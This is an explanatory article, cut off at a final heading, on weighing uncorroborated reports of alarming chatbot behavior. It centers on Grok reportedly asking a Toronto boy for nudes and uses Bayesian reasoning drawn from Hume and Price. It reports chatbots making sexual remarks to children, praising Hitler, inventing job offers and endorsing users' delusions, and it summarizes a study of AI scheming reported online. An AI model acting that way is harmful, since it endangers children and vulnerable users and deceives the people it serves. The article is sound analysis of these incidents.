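# Weighing uncorroborated user reports of alarming chatbot or robot behavior

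## What a report claims, and what is missing when nobody else saw it

People who use chatbots, talking toys and household robots sometimes report that the system said or did something alarming, such as making a sexual remark to a child or a movement that nobody commanded. Often the only evidence at first is an *uncorroborated report*, which is one person's account of an event, with no recording, log or second witness yet available to the person judging it. A *log* is a record that the device or its provider keeps of inputs, outputs, settings and model version. The person judging may work for the developer, a regulator or a newspaper, and has to decide how far to believe the account and what to do about it. This is harder than judging a complaint about an ordinary appliance because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, the company holds most of the records, and the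 user who complains may be a child.

### The Toronto case

In October 2025, Toronto journalist Farah Nasser was driving three children home from school in her Tesla, according to Daily Hive's *Canadian journalist calls out Grok AI chatbot for NSFW request*. Her son was 12, and her daughter and a friend of her daughter's were both 10. The children were talking to Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that had arrived in Canadian Teslas that month, about whether Cristiano Ronaldo or Lionel Messi is the better soccer player. Nasser told CBC News, part of Canada's public broadcaster, that Grok then asked her son, "Why don't you send me some nudes?" MobileSyrup's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI reportedly asked Toronto boy to send nudes* notes that CBC could not verify the conversation.

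As many as four people may have heard the line, but the public account comes from one of them. Nasser has no recording of it because she was driving. She does have a video from just afterwards, when she had pulled into the garage, sent the children inside and tried to get Grok to say it again. Creative Good's *More reasons to avoid Tesla and Musk* (2025) prints a transcript. Nasser first asked what Grok had last said, and it replied, "That's impossible to know, you weirdo." She mentioned Ronaldo and Messi, and Grok blamed the earlier chat on an "evil twin". She then told Grok it had asked her to send something, and asked what that was. It replied, "A nude, probably." When she asked why, Grok said it was "literally dying of horniness". She objected that it had been talking to a ten-year-old (her son is 12). Grok denied this, called such a thing illegal, and suggested it had meant to ask for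 a newt.

Nasser said that the car's "not safe for work" (NSFW) setting, which is for adult content, was off. Kids mode was off too. Her son had picked a voice named Gork, which the menu described only as a "lazy male". That label is a large part of her complaint. Accardi, in *Tesla’s Dashboard Grok AI Makes An Inappropriate Request To Kids*, quotes her as saying that a label like "R-rated" or "spicy" would have kept her child from pressing the button. The boy had used Grok before without trouble, to ask how much sugar was in his sister's dessert.

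xAI answered CBC with what looked like an automated message, "Legacy media lies," and Daily Hive got the same three words. Tesla did not reply to CBC. The message from xAI neither confirmed nor denied anything about the conversation itself. xAI's terms do exclude children under 13 and require a parent's permission for teenagers. Those terms bear on who was responsible for the boy's using Grok, and have no bearing on whether Grok said the words.

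The story changed as outlets repeated it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Accused of Asking Nudes From Minor* said under its headline that "child-safe settings" were on, which is hard to reconcile with kids mode being off. The radio station VOCM reported that Grok asked the boy whether he had any nude pictures of himself. OECD's *Tesla Grok AI Chatbot Solicits Nudes from 12-Year-Old in Toronto*, an AI-written entry in an international incident monitor, first says that Grok "reportedly" made the request and then classes the event as "a realized harm". Anyone who learned of the case from one of these would be judging a somewhat different report from the one Nasser made, so it helps to go back to the reporter's own earliest words.

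### Occurrence, cause and tendency

Nasser captioned her video "WARNING Parents", and a warning like that contains several claims. The *occurrence claim* is that the system produced this output or movement on this occasion, in this case that Grok asked a boy for nudes during that drive. The *cause claim* is about why it happened, whether through a model fault, a setting, a hacker or the user's own prompting. The *tendency claim* is that the system would do the same to other users at some rate. The warning is useful to other parents only if the tendency claim is true.

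Evidence for the occurrence claim has to come from that one drive. A recording would nearly settle it, and so would xAI's log of the session, if xAI kept one. Separate accounts from the children would help, even if one gives less weight to witnesses aged ten and twelve. The garage video is weaker evidence than it looks, because chatbots tend to go along with whatever a question presupposes. *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, shows ChatGPT apologizing for having urged a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive, in a conversation that never happened. Nasser's question likewise presupposed that Grok had asked her to send something.

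Still, the word "nude" came from Grok, not from her. If the persona used the word with an adult who hadn't said it, it could have done the same with a boy a little earlier. The video therefore supports the tendency claim, which in turn gives some support to the occurrence claim. That support would be stronger if anyone could show that Grok still had access to the earlier conversation when it answered.

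A recording doesn't always settle the dispute either. InsideEVs' *‘Ain’t No Way It Said That’: Tesla Driver Uses Grok* suspected that other viral clips of a foul-mouthed Grok in Teslas were staged or came from an unauthorized modification, partly because Tesla's support page did not mention an unfiltered profanity mode. But Tesla's own page, *Grok*, now advertises personalities "ranging from Storyteller to Unhinged", and Auto Express lists five modes rated 18+, including one named "Sexy". Some clips may still be fakes, but the missing documentation was a poor reason to think so.

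The claim about cause can stay unsettled even when nobody doubts the event. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025) recounts that Musk said the model had been "too eager to please", while others blamed the internet culture xAI had trained it on. xAI then ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see whether the behavior stopped. Willison (2025) quotes the company's statement, which attributes the behavior to three lines in Grok's hidden instructions, including one to reply "just like a human". Finding those lines required the ability to edit the instructions and rerun the system, which an ordinary user does not have.

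A user can ask the chatbot for its reasons, as Nasser did, but the answer is very weak evidence. A chatbot asked to explain itself "will make up a plausible justification", in the words of *AI chatbots don't know why they did it*, because it learned from text in which people justify themselves. "Dying of horniness" fits the Gork persona but doesn't establish the cause. The boy had switched to Gork before the soccer debate, which is a better clue. It makes the persona an obvious possible cause, though one conversation isn't enough to prove it.

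Showing that Grok has a tendency to do this would take many trials or many users. Nobody disputes that Grok can talk about sex in a Tesla, since xAI offers modes for it. Nasser's report suggests that it will also do so unasked, to a child, with the adult setting off. The nearest independent tests are in Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* explains that the testers used accounts for ages 13 to 17 and tried several modes, including the default and Kids Mode. One finding, according to Robbie Torney, who heads the group's AI assessments, was that "Kids Mode doesn't work." This makes Nasser's account easier to believe. But the group published three months after the drive, and it tested the mobile app, the website and the account on X, not the Gork voice in a car.

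### When the report is wrong and the fault is real

Suppose Nasser misheard some other crude joke. The occurrence claim, as she worded it, would then be false, and her report would be a *false alarm*, which is a report whose occurrence claim is untrue, whether through deceit, error or rumor. Suppose instead that the children had been egging Grok on and the request was a reply to something they said. The occurrence claim would then be true, but her account of the cause would need correcting.

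The garage video would still be useful evidence after either discovery. It shows Grok talking sexually while, by her account, its adult setting was off. It also shows Grok, when told about a child, replying that such a request is illegal "unless you're role playing as one". The menu would still be useful too, because it offers any passenger a vulgar persona labelled "lazy male". A developer who closed the case after finding the quotation inaccurate would lose two useful bug reports.

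A report can also be right that something happened but wrong about the cause. A parent may insist that a hacker got into the family's robot when an overnight software update changed how it moves. Whoever handles the report does better to judge each claim separately than to label the whole report true or false.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from text to estimate which *token* (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. To write a reply, the program computes a probability for every candidate token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called *sampling*. Suppose that after "Why don't you" the model gives "tell" a 60 percent chance, "ask" 39 percent and "send" 1 percent. On average, 99 replies in 100 will continue harmlessly with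 "tell" or "ask", and one will continue with "send". Every later word depends on that choice. Developers can adjust the probabilities with a setting called *temperature*, and a higher temperature makes unlikely words more likely to be picked. Getting a polite answer when repeating a question therefore doesn't show that the chatbot never gave the rude answer a user reported.

The probabilities depend on all the text the model is given, and the user sees only part of it. The operator starts that text with a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. A *persona* such as Gork is a character the operator creates, usually with these instructions and a particular voice. In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin quote the instructions for Ani, another of Grok's characters: "You're always a little horny". Two people using the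 same app with different personas are in effect talking to different products.

*Memory* also varies from user to user. The model has the current conversation, up to a length limit, and some services add stored notes from earlier chats. The *model version* can change too. Operators replace models and rewrite system prompts when they like, often without telling anyone. Musk announced an improved Grok on a Friday in July 2025, and by the following Tuesday it was calling itself MechaHitler, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Testing Grok the day before the announcement would have revealed little about how it behaved that Tuesday. Such changes make a report without a date and time much harder to check.

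Many talking toys and household robots contain only a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection, while the model runs on a company's servers. One program turns the user's speech into text, the model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. Each stage can go wrong by itself. If the first program mistakes an innocent word for a rude one, the model will respond to the rude one, and the toy will seem vulgar to anyone listening.

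An intruder who has the owner's password, or has found a flaw in the software, may also be able to speak through a connected device's speaker or drive its wheels. The report could then be true even if a log of the model's outputs showed nothing unusual, because the model was not involved. What the chatbot can control also matters. Tesla states that Grok issues no commands to the vehicle, so a driver who reported that Grok had turned the steering wheel would probably be wrong about the cause, even if the wheel did turn.

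### Who receives the report, and what they can see

A company's support desk ought to be the best place to complain, since it can usually look up the account and ask an engineer for the log, but Tesla's cannot do this for conversations with Grok. Tesla says that these conversations stay anonymous to it and that nothing links them to the customer or the car, so an agent who had Nasser's name and license plate would have no conversation to retrieve. xAI processes the speech, and Fortune (2025) pointed out that its privacy policy says it collects personal information. At least some audio from cars reached people at xAI, because a manager told Siddiqui and colleagues that staff training Grok for sexual conversation had to listen to lewd exchanges between Tesla occupants and the chatbot. This does not show whether xAI kept Nasser's conversation. A complaint would also have to reach the right team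 at xAI. Safety teams at X, which had merged with xAI, struggled to work out which team to contact, and a parent in Toronto would be unlikely to find it easier.

Apart from regulators, the other channels have less access to the evidence. An app store receives a star rating and a few lines of text, without the conversation, and the car's version of Grok has no store page because it comes with the vehicle software. On a forum or a video site, strangers can add their own experiences, but they cannot inspect the settings or the account. Nasser's clip had more than 3 million views, according to BroBible's *‘WARNING Parents’: Kids Debate Messi Vs. Ronaldo In A Tesla*, but none of those viewers had been in the car. A journalist can interview the family, look at the menu and press the company for an answer, though when CBC asked for one, the reply was "Legacy media lies". A regulator usually starts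 with only a complaint form, but in many countries it can order a company to hand over any records that still exist.

### Uncorroborated and unverifiable

"Uncorroborated" describes the evidence one judge has at one time. Nasser's report was uncorroborated for CBC when CBC published. If xAI had kept the session, an employee there could have corroborated it in an afternoon, though what happened in the car would have been the same. A report is *unverifiable* only if no record, witness or test could settle the claim, now or later. CBC's failure to verify the conversation did not show that the report was unverifiable, since there were three children to ask and there may have been a log. Tesla also lets users sign in and sync their history or talk as guests without an account, so the family's own history might have included the words if someone had signed in.

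These ways of checking a report disappear at different speeds. Companies delete logs on a schedule, and children's memories fade or absorb what the adults around them keep repeating. Once an operator retires a model version, outsiders can no longer test it. The claim that the event happened usually becomes hard to check first, because it concerns a single moment. The claim that the system tends to behave this way can be tested for as long as the same version is in use. If nobody asks for the log, a report that could have been corroborated in its first week may be impossible to verify by the end of the year.

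## How far a single report should change a belief

Until a log or a second witness turns up, whoever is judging has only one person's word, and has to decide how much that word should count. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century minister and mathematician Thomas Bayes, gives an exact answer. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 50 percent chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 90 percent chance is 9 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

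odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

For an occurrence claim, the odds before the report come from the *base rate*, how common something is in a population. If 1 user in 1,000 sees some output in a month, the odds that a given user saw it are 1:999. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a user who saw the output would report it 1 time in 10, and a user who had not seen it would report it 1 time in 100,000. The likelihood ratio is then 10,000, and multiplying the original odds by it raises them from 1:999 to about 10:1.

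The reporter's honesty matters only through its effect on how likely the report would be if the behavior happened and how likely it would be if it didn't. A report from an honest person can still be wrong because they misheard the toy, and a habitual liar may have no reason to lie about what a toy said.

### Hume, Price and the lottery

The best-known argument for distrusting reports of strange events is in David Hume's essay "Of Miracles", published in 1748 in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. When someone claims to have seen a dead man come back to life, Hume asks whether it would be more surprising for the witness to be lying or mistaken, or for the event to have happened. He would "always reject the greater miracle". The argument applies less strongly to events that are merely unusual, since testimony loses force in proportion to the strangeness of what it reports. Hume's target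 was religion, but a support agent who thinks "the kid probably made it up" is using the same argument.

Richard Price, a minister who had arranged the posthumous publication of Bayes' work, replied in 1767 that people rightly believe very improbable things on slight testimony every day. Suppose a newspaper is correct two times out of three, and it reports that a woman has had triplets or that lightning has killed a man. Each event is much rarer than a newspaper error, yet a reader who rejected all such stories would be rejecting stories that are, by assumption, mostly true. A lottery is a more extreme case, because any particular result is almost infinitely improbable beforehand, yet an ordinary report convinces everybody of it. John Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* reprints both Hume's and Price's texts and reworks the dispute with modern probability theory.

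Peter Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, shows where Hume's comparison goes wrong, using the example of a newspaper that prints the correct winning lottery number 99 times in 100. A reader who holds one of 1,000 tickets sees her number in the paper. By Hume's test, she should disbelieve the report, because the paper's chance of error (1 in 100) is higher than her chance of winning was (1 in 1,000). But an error could have produced any of 999 wrong numbers, so the chance that she lost and the paper printed her number by mistake is 1 in 100,000. The chance that she won and the paper got it right is 99 in 100,000, so she should be 99 percent sure that she has won.

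Price then took the point too far. He imagined a witness who is wrong one time in ten and reports drawing a black ball from a heap. He claimed that the odds of the ball being black are then 9 to 1, whether the heap holds 33 black balls in 100 or only one. But with one black ball, 100 draws yield on average 0.9 correct reports of black and 9.9 white balls that the witness miscalls black, so a report of black is true about 1 time in 12. In Earman's version, with one white ball among 1,000, the same witness's report of white is true 1 time in 112. Hume was right about cases like these, and Millican credits him with spotting what psychologists now call the base rate fallacy, which is ignoring how rare something is after a positive result.

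The lottery and the heap differ in how errors are distributed. A mistaken lottery report could name any of hundreds of wrong numbers, so it will rarely name the one in question. The heap has only two colors, so anyone who misreports a common ball's color reports the rare one. Earman concludes that there is no general answer about miracles, because the answer depends on which pattern the case resembles.

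In a report of strange machine behavior, the exact words are like a lottery number. Almost any sentence a chatbot produces was very improbable beforehand, so the improbability of the exact words "Why don't you send me some nudes?" is no reason to doubt Farah Nasser. The general kind of output is more like the rare ball, because people who mishear, exaggerate or invent disproportionately report sex, threats and robots that move by themselves. Price recognized this too. He would believe at once that number 1500 came first in a lottery but hesitate over number 1, although the two are equally likely, because a person might invent number 1 to cause a stir.

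Millican proposes a repaired version of Hume's maxim that applies here. Testimony cannot make an improbable event more likely than not unless a false report of that very event would be rarer than the event itself. Earman is harsher and reads the original maxim as a tautology. With Millican's version, a developer can move from vaguely doubting the reporter to asking how often people who never encountered this output report it anyway.

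### Five true reports and five false ones

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and one in a million of them encounters a certain alarming output in a given month. That is 100 people. If 5 percent of them report it, *under-reporting* is 95 percent and there are five true reports. If one user in 20 million reports the output falsely, there are also five false reports. If nothing distinguishes the ten reports, each is 50 percent likely to be true, even though only one user in a million encountered the output.

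Bayes' rule gives the same result. Before the report, the odds that a given user saw the output are 1 to 999,999. The likelihood ratio is 1 in 20 divided by 1 in 20,000,000, which is 1,000,000. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 1 after the report. An ordinary complaint from an unremarkable user raises the odds a millionfold because people so rarely make this complaint without cause.

The example passes Millican's test, since the event is 20 times as common as a false report of it. But a report is still as likely to be false as true, because 19 in 20 of the people affected don't report the event. His condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient. A report is more likely true than false only if the rate of the event *times the share of affected people who report it* exceeds the rate of false reports.

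If the output were ten times rarer, reaching 1 user in 10,000,000, ten people would see it and together send an average of half a report a month. The five false reports would still arrive, so the chance that any one report is true would be 0.5 divided by 5.5, or about 9 percent. The judge should therefore believe a report much less than in the more common case, even if the same person makes it in the same words.

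| Change to the example | True reports a month | False reports a month | Chance that a report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Output ten times rarer | 0.5 | 5 | 9% |
| Output ten times as common | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| Only 1% of those affected report it | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| False reports ten times as common | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| True and false reports both ten times as common | 50 | 50 | 50% |

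The number of users does not change the last column. A product with 10 million users would get, on average, half a true report and half a false one each month, so a report would still have a 50 percent chance of being true.

These rates are invented, and a developer with a new product may know the real base rate only to within a factor of ten in either direction. That uncertainty alone means the report could be anywhere from 9 to 91 percent likely to be true. Arguing over whether the user seems sincere will not resolve that much uncertainty. Whether a 9 percent chance is enough to act on depends on how harmful it would be to act on a false report or ignore a true one.

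### What makes one report stronger than another

The ten reports would differ in practice, and their differences are evidence about which ones are true. Each feature of a report multiplies the odds that it is true by how often that feature appears in true reports divided by how often it appears in false ones. Suppose 60 percent of true reports give the time, the persona and the words just before the alarming line, and 20 percent of false reports do. Including those details triples the odds that a report is true, which raises its probability from 50 percent to 75 percent.

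Details that are easy to invent are worth little, because they appear in both true and false reports. Details that someone can check are worth more, because a liar has reason to avoid them. But a detail can make lying less likely without making an honest mistake less likely. Nasser named the voice, Gork, and its menu label, "lazy male", which is some evidence that she didn't invent the whole drive. It is hardly any evidence that she heard Gork correctly, because she would have described the same menu if she had misheard.

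A witness with no money at stake may still have a reason other than the truth to make a particular claim. In one of Price's examples, a group of people bet that a certain number will come first in a lottery. A man who knows of the bet, but has no money on it, tells them that number won, and they doubt him. They believe a stranger who tells them the same thing without having heard of the bet, because only the result itself would have led him to pick that number. Earman takes a related case from the mathematician Laplace, in which the witness has a side bet on ticket 79. If she is wrong one time in ten and all her false reports name 79, then in a lottery of 1,000 tickets her report of 79 is true only about 1 time in 100. If her false reports were spread evenly over the losing tickets, it would be true 9 times in 10.

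A user's desire for a refund, a lawsuit or an audience counts against a report only to the extent that such motives are more common among people who make false reports than among people who make true ones. A parent whose child really was frightened by a toy will also want a refund. Hume gave extra weight to witnesses who would lose a great deal if caught lying. A journalist like Nasser could gain an audience with her report but would risk her reputation by lying, so her profession alone doesn't make the report much more or less likely to be true.

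A report is far stronger evidence when it includes something the reporter could not otherwise have known. A seven-year-old might say that her toy called itself by a name that appears only in the manufacturer's unpublished instructions. Perhaps 1 true report in 10 would include that name, and 1 false report in 100,000 would include it by luck. The name would then multiply the odds that the report is true by 10,000, raising its probability from 9 percent to 99.9 percent. Only someone inside the company could recognize such evidence, which is a good reason to have people who have seen the instructions read complaints first. The evidence also loses its value once the instructions are public. After newspapers printed the instructions for Grok's character Ani, for example, anyone could quote them.

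When a report matches a known failure, the match mostly changes the odds one should have assigned before the report. Common Sense Media found that Grok's Kids Mode did not work, which is a reason to think sexual replies to children are more common than one had supposed, and so to raise the base rate. The likelihood ratio also rises if the report matches details of the failure that the public has not seen. Anyone who has already raised the base rate because of the known failure should not count that failure again as evidence about this reporter.

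Earlier publicity can prompt both false and true reports. Hume observed that gossip about marriages spreads fastest in small towns, because people enjoy being first with the news. A viral video about a chatbot gives other users a story to copy, and gives anxious users a way to interpret a sentence they only half heard. If false reports become ten times as common, a report that had a 50 percent chance of being true now has a 9 percent chance. But the same video may prompt people who really encountered the output to come forward, and if true reports grow equally fast, the chance stays at 50 percent. Only 100 people encountered the output and five of them were already reporting it, so true reports can grow at most twentyfold, while false ones can come from 100 million people. A complaint filed before the story broke avoids this problem, so the date is worth checking.

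### "I have never heard of this"

Support staff and engineers often respond to a strange report by saying they have never heard of such a thing. Hume described an Indian prince who refused to believe in ice for the same reason. He held that the prince "reasoned justly" in demanding strong testimony, but conceded in a later footnote that people in hot countries had never seen water in a Muscovy winter, and so could not be positive about what happens to it there. Earman finds this defense muddled, since all reasoning from experience extends from conditions one has seen to conditions one hasn't. The footnote is still excellent advice for an engineer, because someone who has only used the default voice, as an adult, in an office, can't be positive about how the system behaves in other conditions.

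A lack of reports is also evidence, and the same rule applies to it. In the example, a real fault would produce five true reports a month. Leaving false reports aside, a support agent who handles 1 percent of all complaints would see one about every 20 months. The agent would have a 95 percent chance of hearing nothing this month if the fault is real and a 100 percent chance if it is not, so hearing nothing should barely change the agent's mind. For a manager who sees every complaint, the chance of hearing nothing if the fault is real is under 1 percent. A month without reports would therefore be strong evidence, roughly 150 to 1, against a fault that common, assuming that complaints do reach the manager.

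When a product has fewer users, the absence of other reports is even weaker evidence against a single report. At the same rates, a product with 100,000 users would generate one true report about every 17 years. Grok had been in Canadian Teslas for less than a month when Nasser made her complaint, so hardly anyone there had had the chance to hear it misbehave.

Even a very long period without reports of a behavior should not reduce its probability to zero. Earman objects that if uniform experience made a rule certain, as Hume seems to have thought, no later evidence could overturn it. Physicists have observed immense numbers of protons without seeing one decay, but they still pay for experiments to look for proton decay.

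### Extraordinary claims and very large systems

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the idea is much older. Earman finds a version of it in Peter Annet, a critic of miracles who wrote in Hume's time, and calls it a platitude that believers in miracles also accepted. The slogan is correct when put in terms of odds. A claim that starts at odds of 1 to 999,999 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million just to reach even odds.

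Strong evidence need not look impressive, though the slogan wrongly suggests that it must. Evidence is strong when it would seldom exist unless the claim were true, and plenty of dull evidence meets that test, including the one complaint form in the worked example and the one line of newsprint in the lottery. Hume quotes a Roman saying, "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato", Cato being a byword for integrity. Earman grants that for any given witness, some story is too improbable to accept on that witness's word alone. It does not follow that some story is too improbable for any possible witness to establish.

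An alarming reply from one of the largest chatbots is not necessarily improbable, though the slogan can also lead people to assume it is. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had passed a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that people were already sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day a year earlier. At that volume, a reply with a one-in-a-billion chance would occur two or three times a day on average. Any particular user would be very unlikely to receive it, but someone almost certainly would within a few days.

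Clean test results are weaker evidence against a report than they seem. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, then release it to answer billions a day. If an output has a one-in-a-million chance per reply, a test of 1,000 replies will miss it 99.9 percent of the time, but 2.5 billion replies will contain about 2,500 instances. The researchers estimated how likely each test prompt was to draw out a harmful answer, even when the model usually refused, and extrapolated from the riskiest prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Those forecasts concerned requests for dangerous chemistry and biology, not children's conversations, but a developer could use the method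 to estimate a base rate rather than guess it.

A huge user base does not make an individual report more credible, because false reports increase along with true ones. It only removes the objection that the reported behavior is too rare to have happened to anyone.

Some reports remain improbable however many people use the system, because it has no means of doing what the user describes. A talking toy without wheels, for example, cannot drive across the room. Price saw an "infinite difference" between the improbable and the impossible, and allowed that an apparent impossibility counts against a witness. But he added that people are often wrong about what is impossible, and that good testimony can show this. Tesla's assurance that Grok cannot steer is a company's account of its own software, and a sufficiently good report to the contrary would be a reason to check.

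## How often such reports are true, and how false ones arise

The worked example used invented rates because no known study has checked a set of alarming reports about chatbots, toys or robots against the provider's records and counted how many were true. Such a study would not be hard to design, since a company could draw 500 complaints at random and look up the logs. But only the company has the logs, and it has little to gain from publishing the results.

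The available substitutes are complaint files, surveys, providers' own estimates, and follow-up studies from medicine and software security, where people have checked uncorroborated reports for much longer. None of them directly measures how often reports of alarming chatbot or robot behavior are true, but together they give a rough starting point.

### What people complain about

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, keeps complaints in a database called Consumer Sentinel, which law enforcement uses to look for patterns of fraud. Through a public records request, FedScoop obtained about 200 complaints against companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which it describes in *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*. The FTC doesn't respond to each complaint, and FedScoop could not verify the ones it obtained.

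Most of the file has nothing to do with alarming behavior. People could not cancel a subscription, ran into usage limits that weren't in the advertising, or paid for a year of Claude when they meant to pay for a month. Many lost money to scammers selling a nonexistent xAI cryptocurrency. Several ChatGPT users outside the United States sent nearly identical letters protesting the removal of an older model, GPT-4o. The size of the file is a poor basis for estimating how often chatbots frighten people, because most of the reports are refund disputes.

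The complaints that do allege something disturbing vary widely in how believable they are, as these examples from the file FedScoop released show.

| What the complaint alleges | How far to believe it |
|---|---|
| Grok's character Ani talks explicitly even in kids mode | Likely true, since Common Sense Media's later tests also found that Kids Mode did not work |
| Grok praised Hitler in July 2025 | True, but the complainant was citing news stories |
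| ChatGPT brought up a user's name and school after the user had cleared its memory | Plausible, and an engineer could test it |
| ChatGPT invented a hiring process over three months and wrote two fake job offers | Plausible, and the complaint mentions 50 screenshots, but nothing shows that anyone at OpenAI intended a fraud |
| ChatGPT agreed to penalties of more than $173,000 for sabotaging a user's project | It may well have written this, but a chatbot's agreement doesn't show sabotage or bind OpenAI |
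| OpenAI ran a secret psychological experiment on a user | Very doubtful, since the main evidence is that ChatGPT "confessed" |

In most of these rows, the claim that something happened is easier to believe than the claim about why. Chatbots do invent job offers and promise money. The users then looked for an explanation and settled on fraud, sabotage or secret experiments. A reader who is put off by the explanation may dismiss the event too.

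A separate request to the FTC produced 93 complaints about ChatGPT from roughly a year, according to Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. Some again concerned subscription problems and fake ChatGPT sites, and others alleged that bad advice had made a puppy sick or burned someone's skin. Gizmodo printed several complaints about mental health crises in full. In one, a mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was telling her delusional son not to take his medication and that his parents were dangerous. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, includes hers among seven complaints to the FTC alleging that chatbots had caused or amplified delusions and paranoia.

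Another complaint came from a user in Virginia in their sixties who had been awake for more than 24 hours, afraid of being assassinated. ChatGPT had allegedly presented stories of murder investigations and surveillance and confirmed that they were real. The user's first request was for an investigation of the conversation logs, which someone who had made the conversation up would have little reason to ask for. The request is therefore decent evidence that the conversation exists, even though the account is strange and could easily be dismissed as a symptom. It is no evidence about whether the surveillance was real.

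### Screening posts by the hundred thousand

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) provides the nearest thing to a success rate for public reports. The researchers looked for *scheming*, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers don't share, and for related behavior such as ignoring instructions. They collected 3.4 million posts from X, dated October 2025 to March 2026, that mentioned AI along with words for misbehavior or shock and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420, and a stronger model scored each of those from 0 to 9 on how convincing its evidence was. Only 895 scored 5 or more, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents.

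That is about 1 post in 200, but it does not mean that 199 in 200 reports of AI misbehavior are false. The first model was instructed to keep anything borderline, so the 183,420 posts include many jokes and vague complaints that never reported an event. The second model was instructed to choose the lower score when unsure and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, so true reports with thin evidence would have dropped out too.

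The 698 reports are unconfirmed. Nobody compared them with provider logs, and 516 of them got the minimum passing score of 5, which allows for partial evidence or some doubt about credibility. The researchers tested the scoring model on 52 posts, where it agreed with two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But the experts also saw only the posts, so the test shows that the model is about as good as an expert at judging whether a post looks credible, not that it can detect a careful forgery.

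The passing share also rose from 0.2 percent in the first month to 0.6 percent in the last. Whatever the reason, a developer could not treat a figure that tripled in five months as a constant in Bayes' rule.

### 185 accounts of harm

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed a smaller collection of accounts of harm to mental health. People had sent these to the Human Line Project, a support group, through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Of the 185 usable accounts, 95 came from the person affected and 90 from a relative, partner, friend or other acquaintance. Two human raters with clinical experience coded each account, and a third settled their disagreements.

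The raters found delusional beliefs in 102 accounts (55 percent), and 50 of those also described the chatbot endorsing the beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Many accounts mentioned isolation, broken relationships or lost jobs, and four second-hand accounts described a death by suicide.

The 55 percent figure describes people who went looking for a place to report harm. Someone who has used ChatGPT for three years without incident has no reason to fill in the form, so the study can't show how many users become delusional, and Morrin and colleagues do not claim that it can. They also could not check any individual account. The support group removed names and contact details before passing on the data, which protected the respondents but prevented the researchers from asking anyone for a transcript. They discarded 52 of the original 237 submissions because they were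 empty, duplicated or too thin, not because they were false.

Before the third rater stepped in, the first two agreed only 71 percent of the time on whether an account described delusions (*kappa* = 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If two trained people can disagree about what the same text describes, a support agent with two minutes per ticket will sometimes get it wrong too.

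Loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognized their beliefs as a symptom, was 38 percentage points more common in second-hand accounts than in first-hand ones. The researchers suggest that people who have lost insight may be unable to report it, but also that relatives may write in mainly about the worst cases. A mother like the one in Utah may therefore notice something her son can't, though she may also have seen much less of the conversation than he did.

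### How common the underlying trouble is

Providers can search their own data without waiting for complaints. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week, and 0.01 percent of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites this estimate alongside the company's figure of 800 million weekly users, 0.07 percent of which is 560,000 people.

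This figure describes the users' state, not the chatbot's conduct. Some of those people were surely unwell before they opened the app, and ChatGPT may have answered many of them sensibly. But the figure removes one reason for doubting the mother in Utah, because people in a delusional state talk to ChatGPT every day. Raicu also quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety work at OpenAI, warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that make them look good. The same announcement from OpenAI said that it had reduced undesired responses by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI meant this as good news, but it also means that ChatGPT had been giving bad responses often enough for the company to reduce them.

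In a survey published in 2025, Common Sense Media asked 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 about AI companions, meaning chatbots that people use for personal conversation. About a third of those who had used one reported that it had said or done something that made them uncomfortable. "Uncomfortable" could cover anything from a clumsy joke to a sexual advance, and nobody checked the conversations. Still, the survey suggests that a teenager who says a chatbot was creepy is describing a fairly common experience.

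The number of complaints is tiny compared with these figures. Suppose ChatGPT had replied harmfully to just 1 in 1,000 of the 560,000 people in OpenAI's estimate for one week. That would make 560 cases, compared with seven complaints to the FTC about delusions. The comparison is rough because the FTC mostly hears from Americans, while OpenAI's estimate covers the whole world. Even so, most people who had such an experience evidently did not write to a federal agency about it. The mother in Utah did so after being unable to find a phone number for OpenAI.

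### What medicine found about under-reporting

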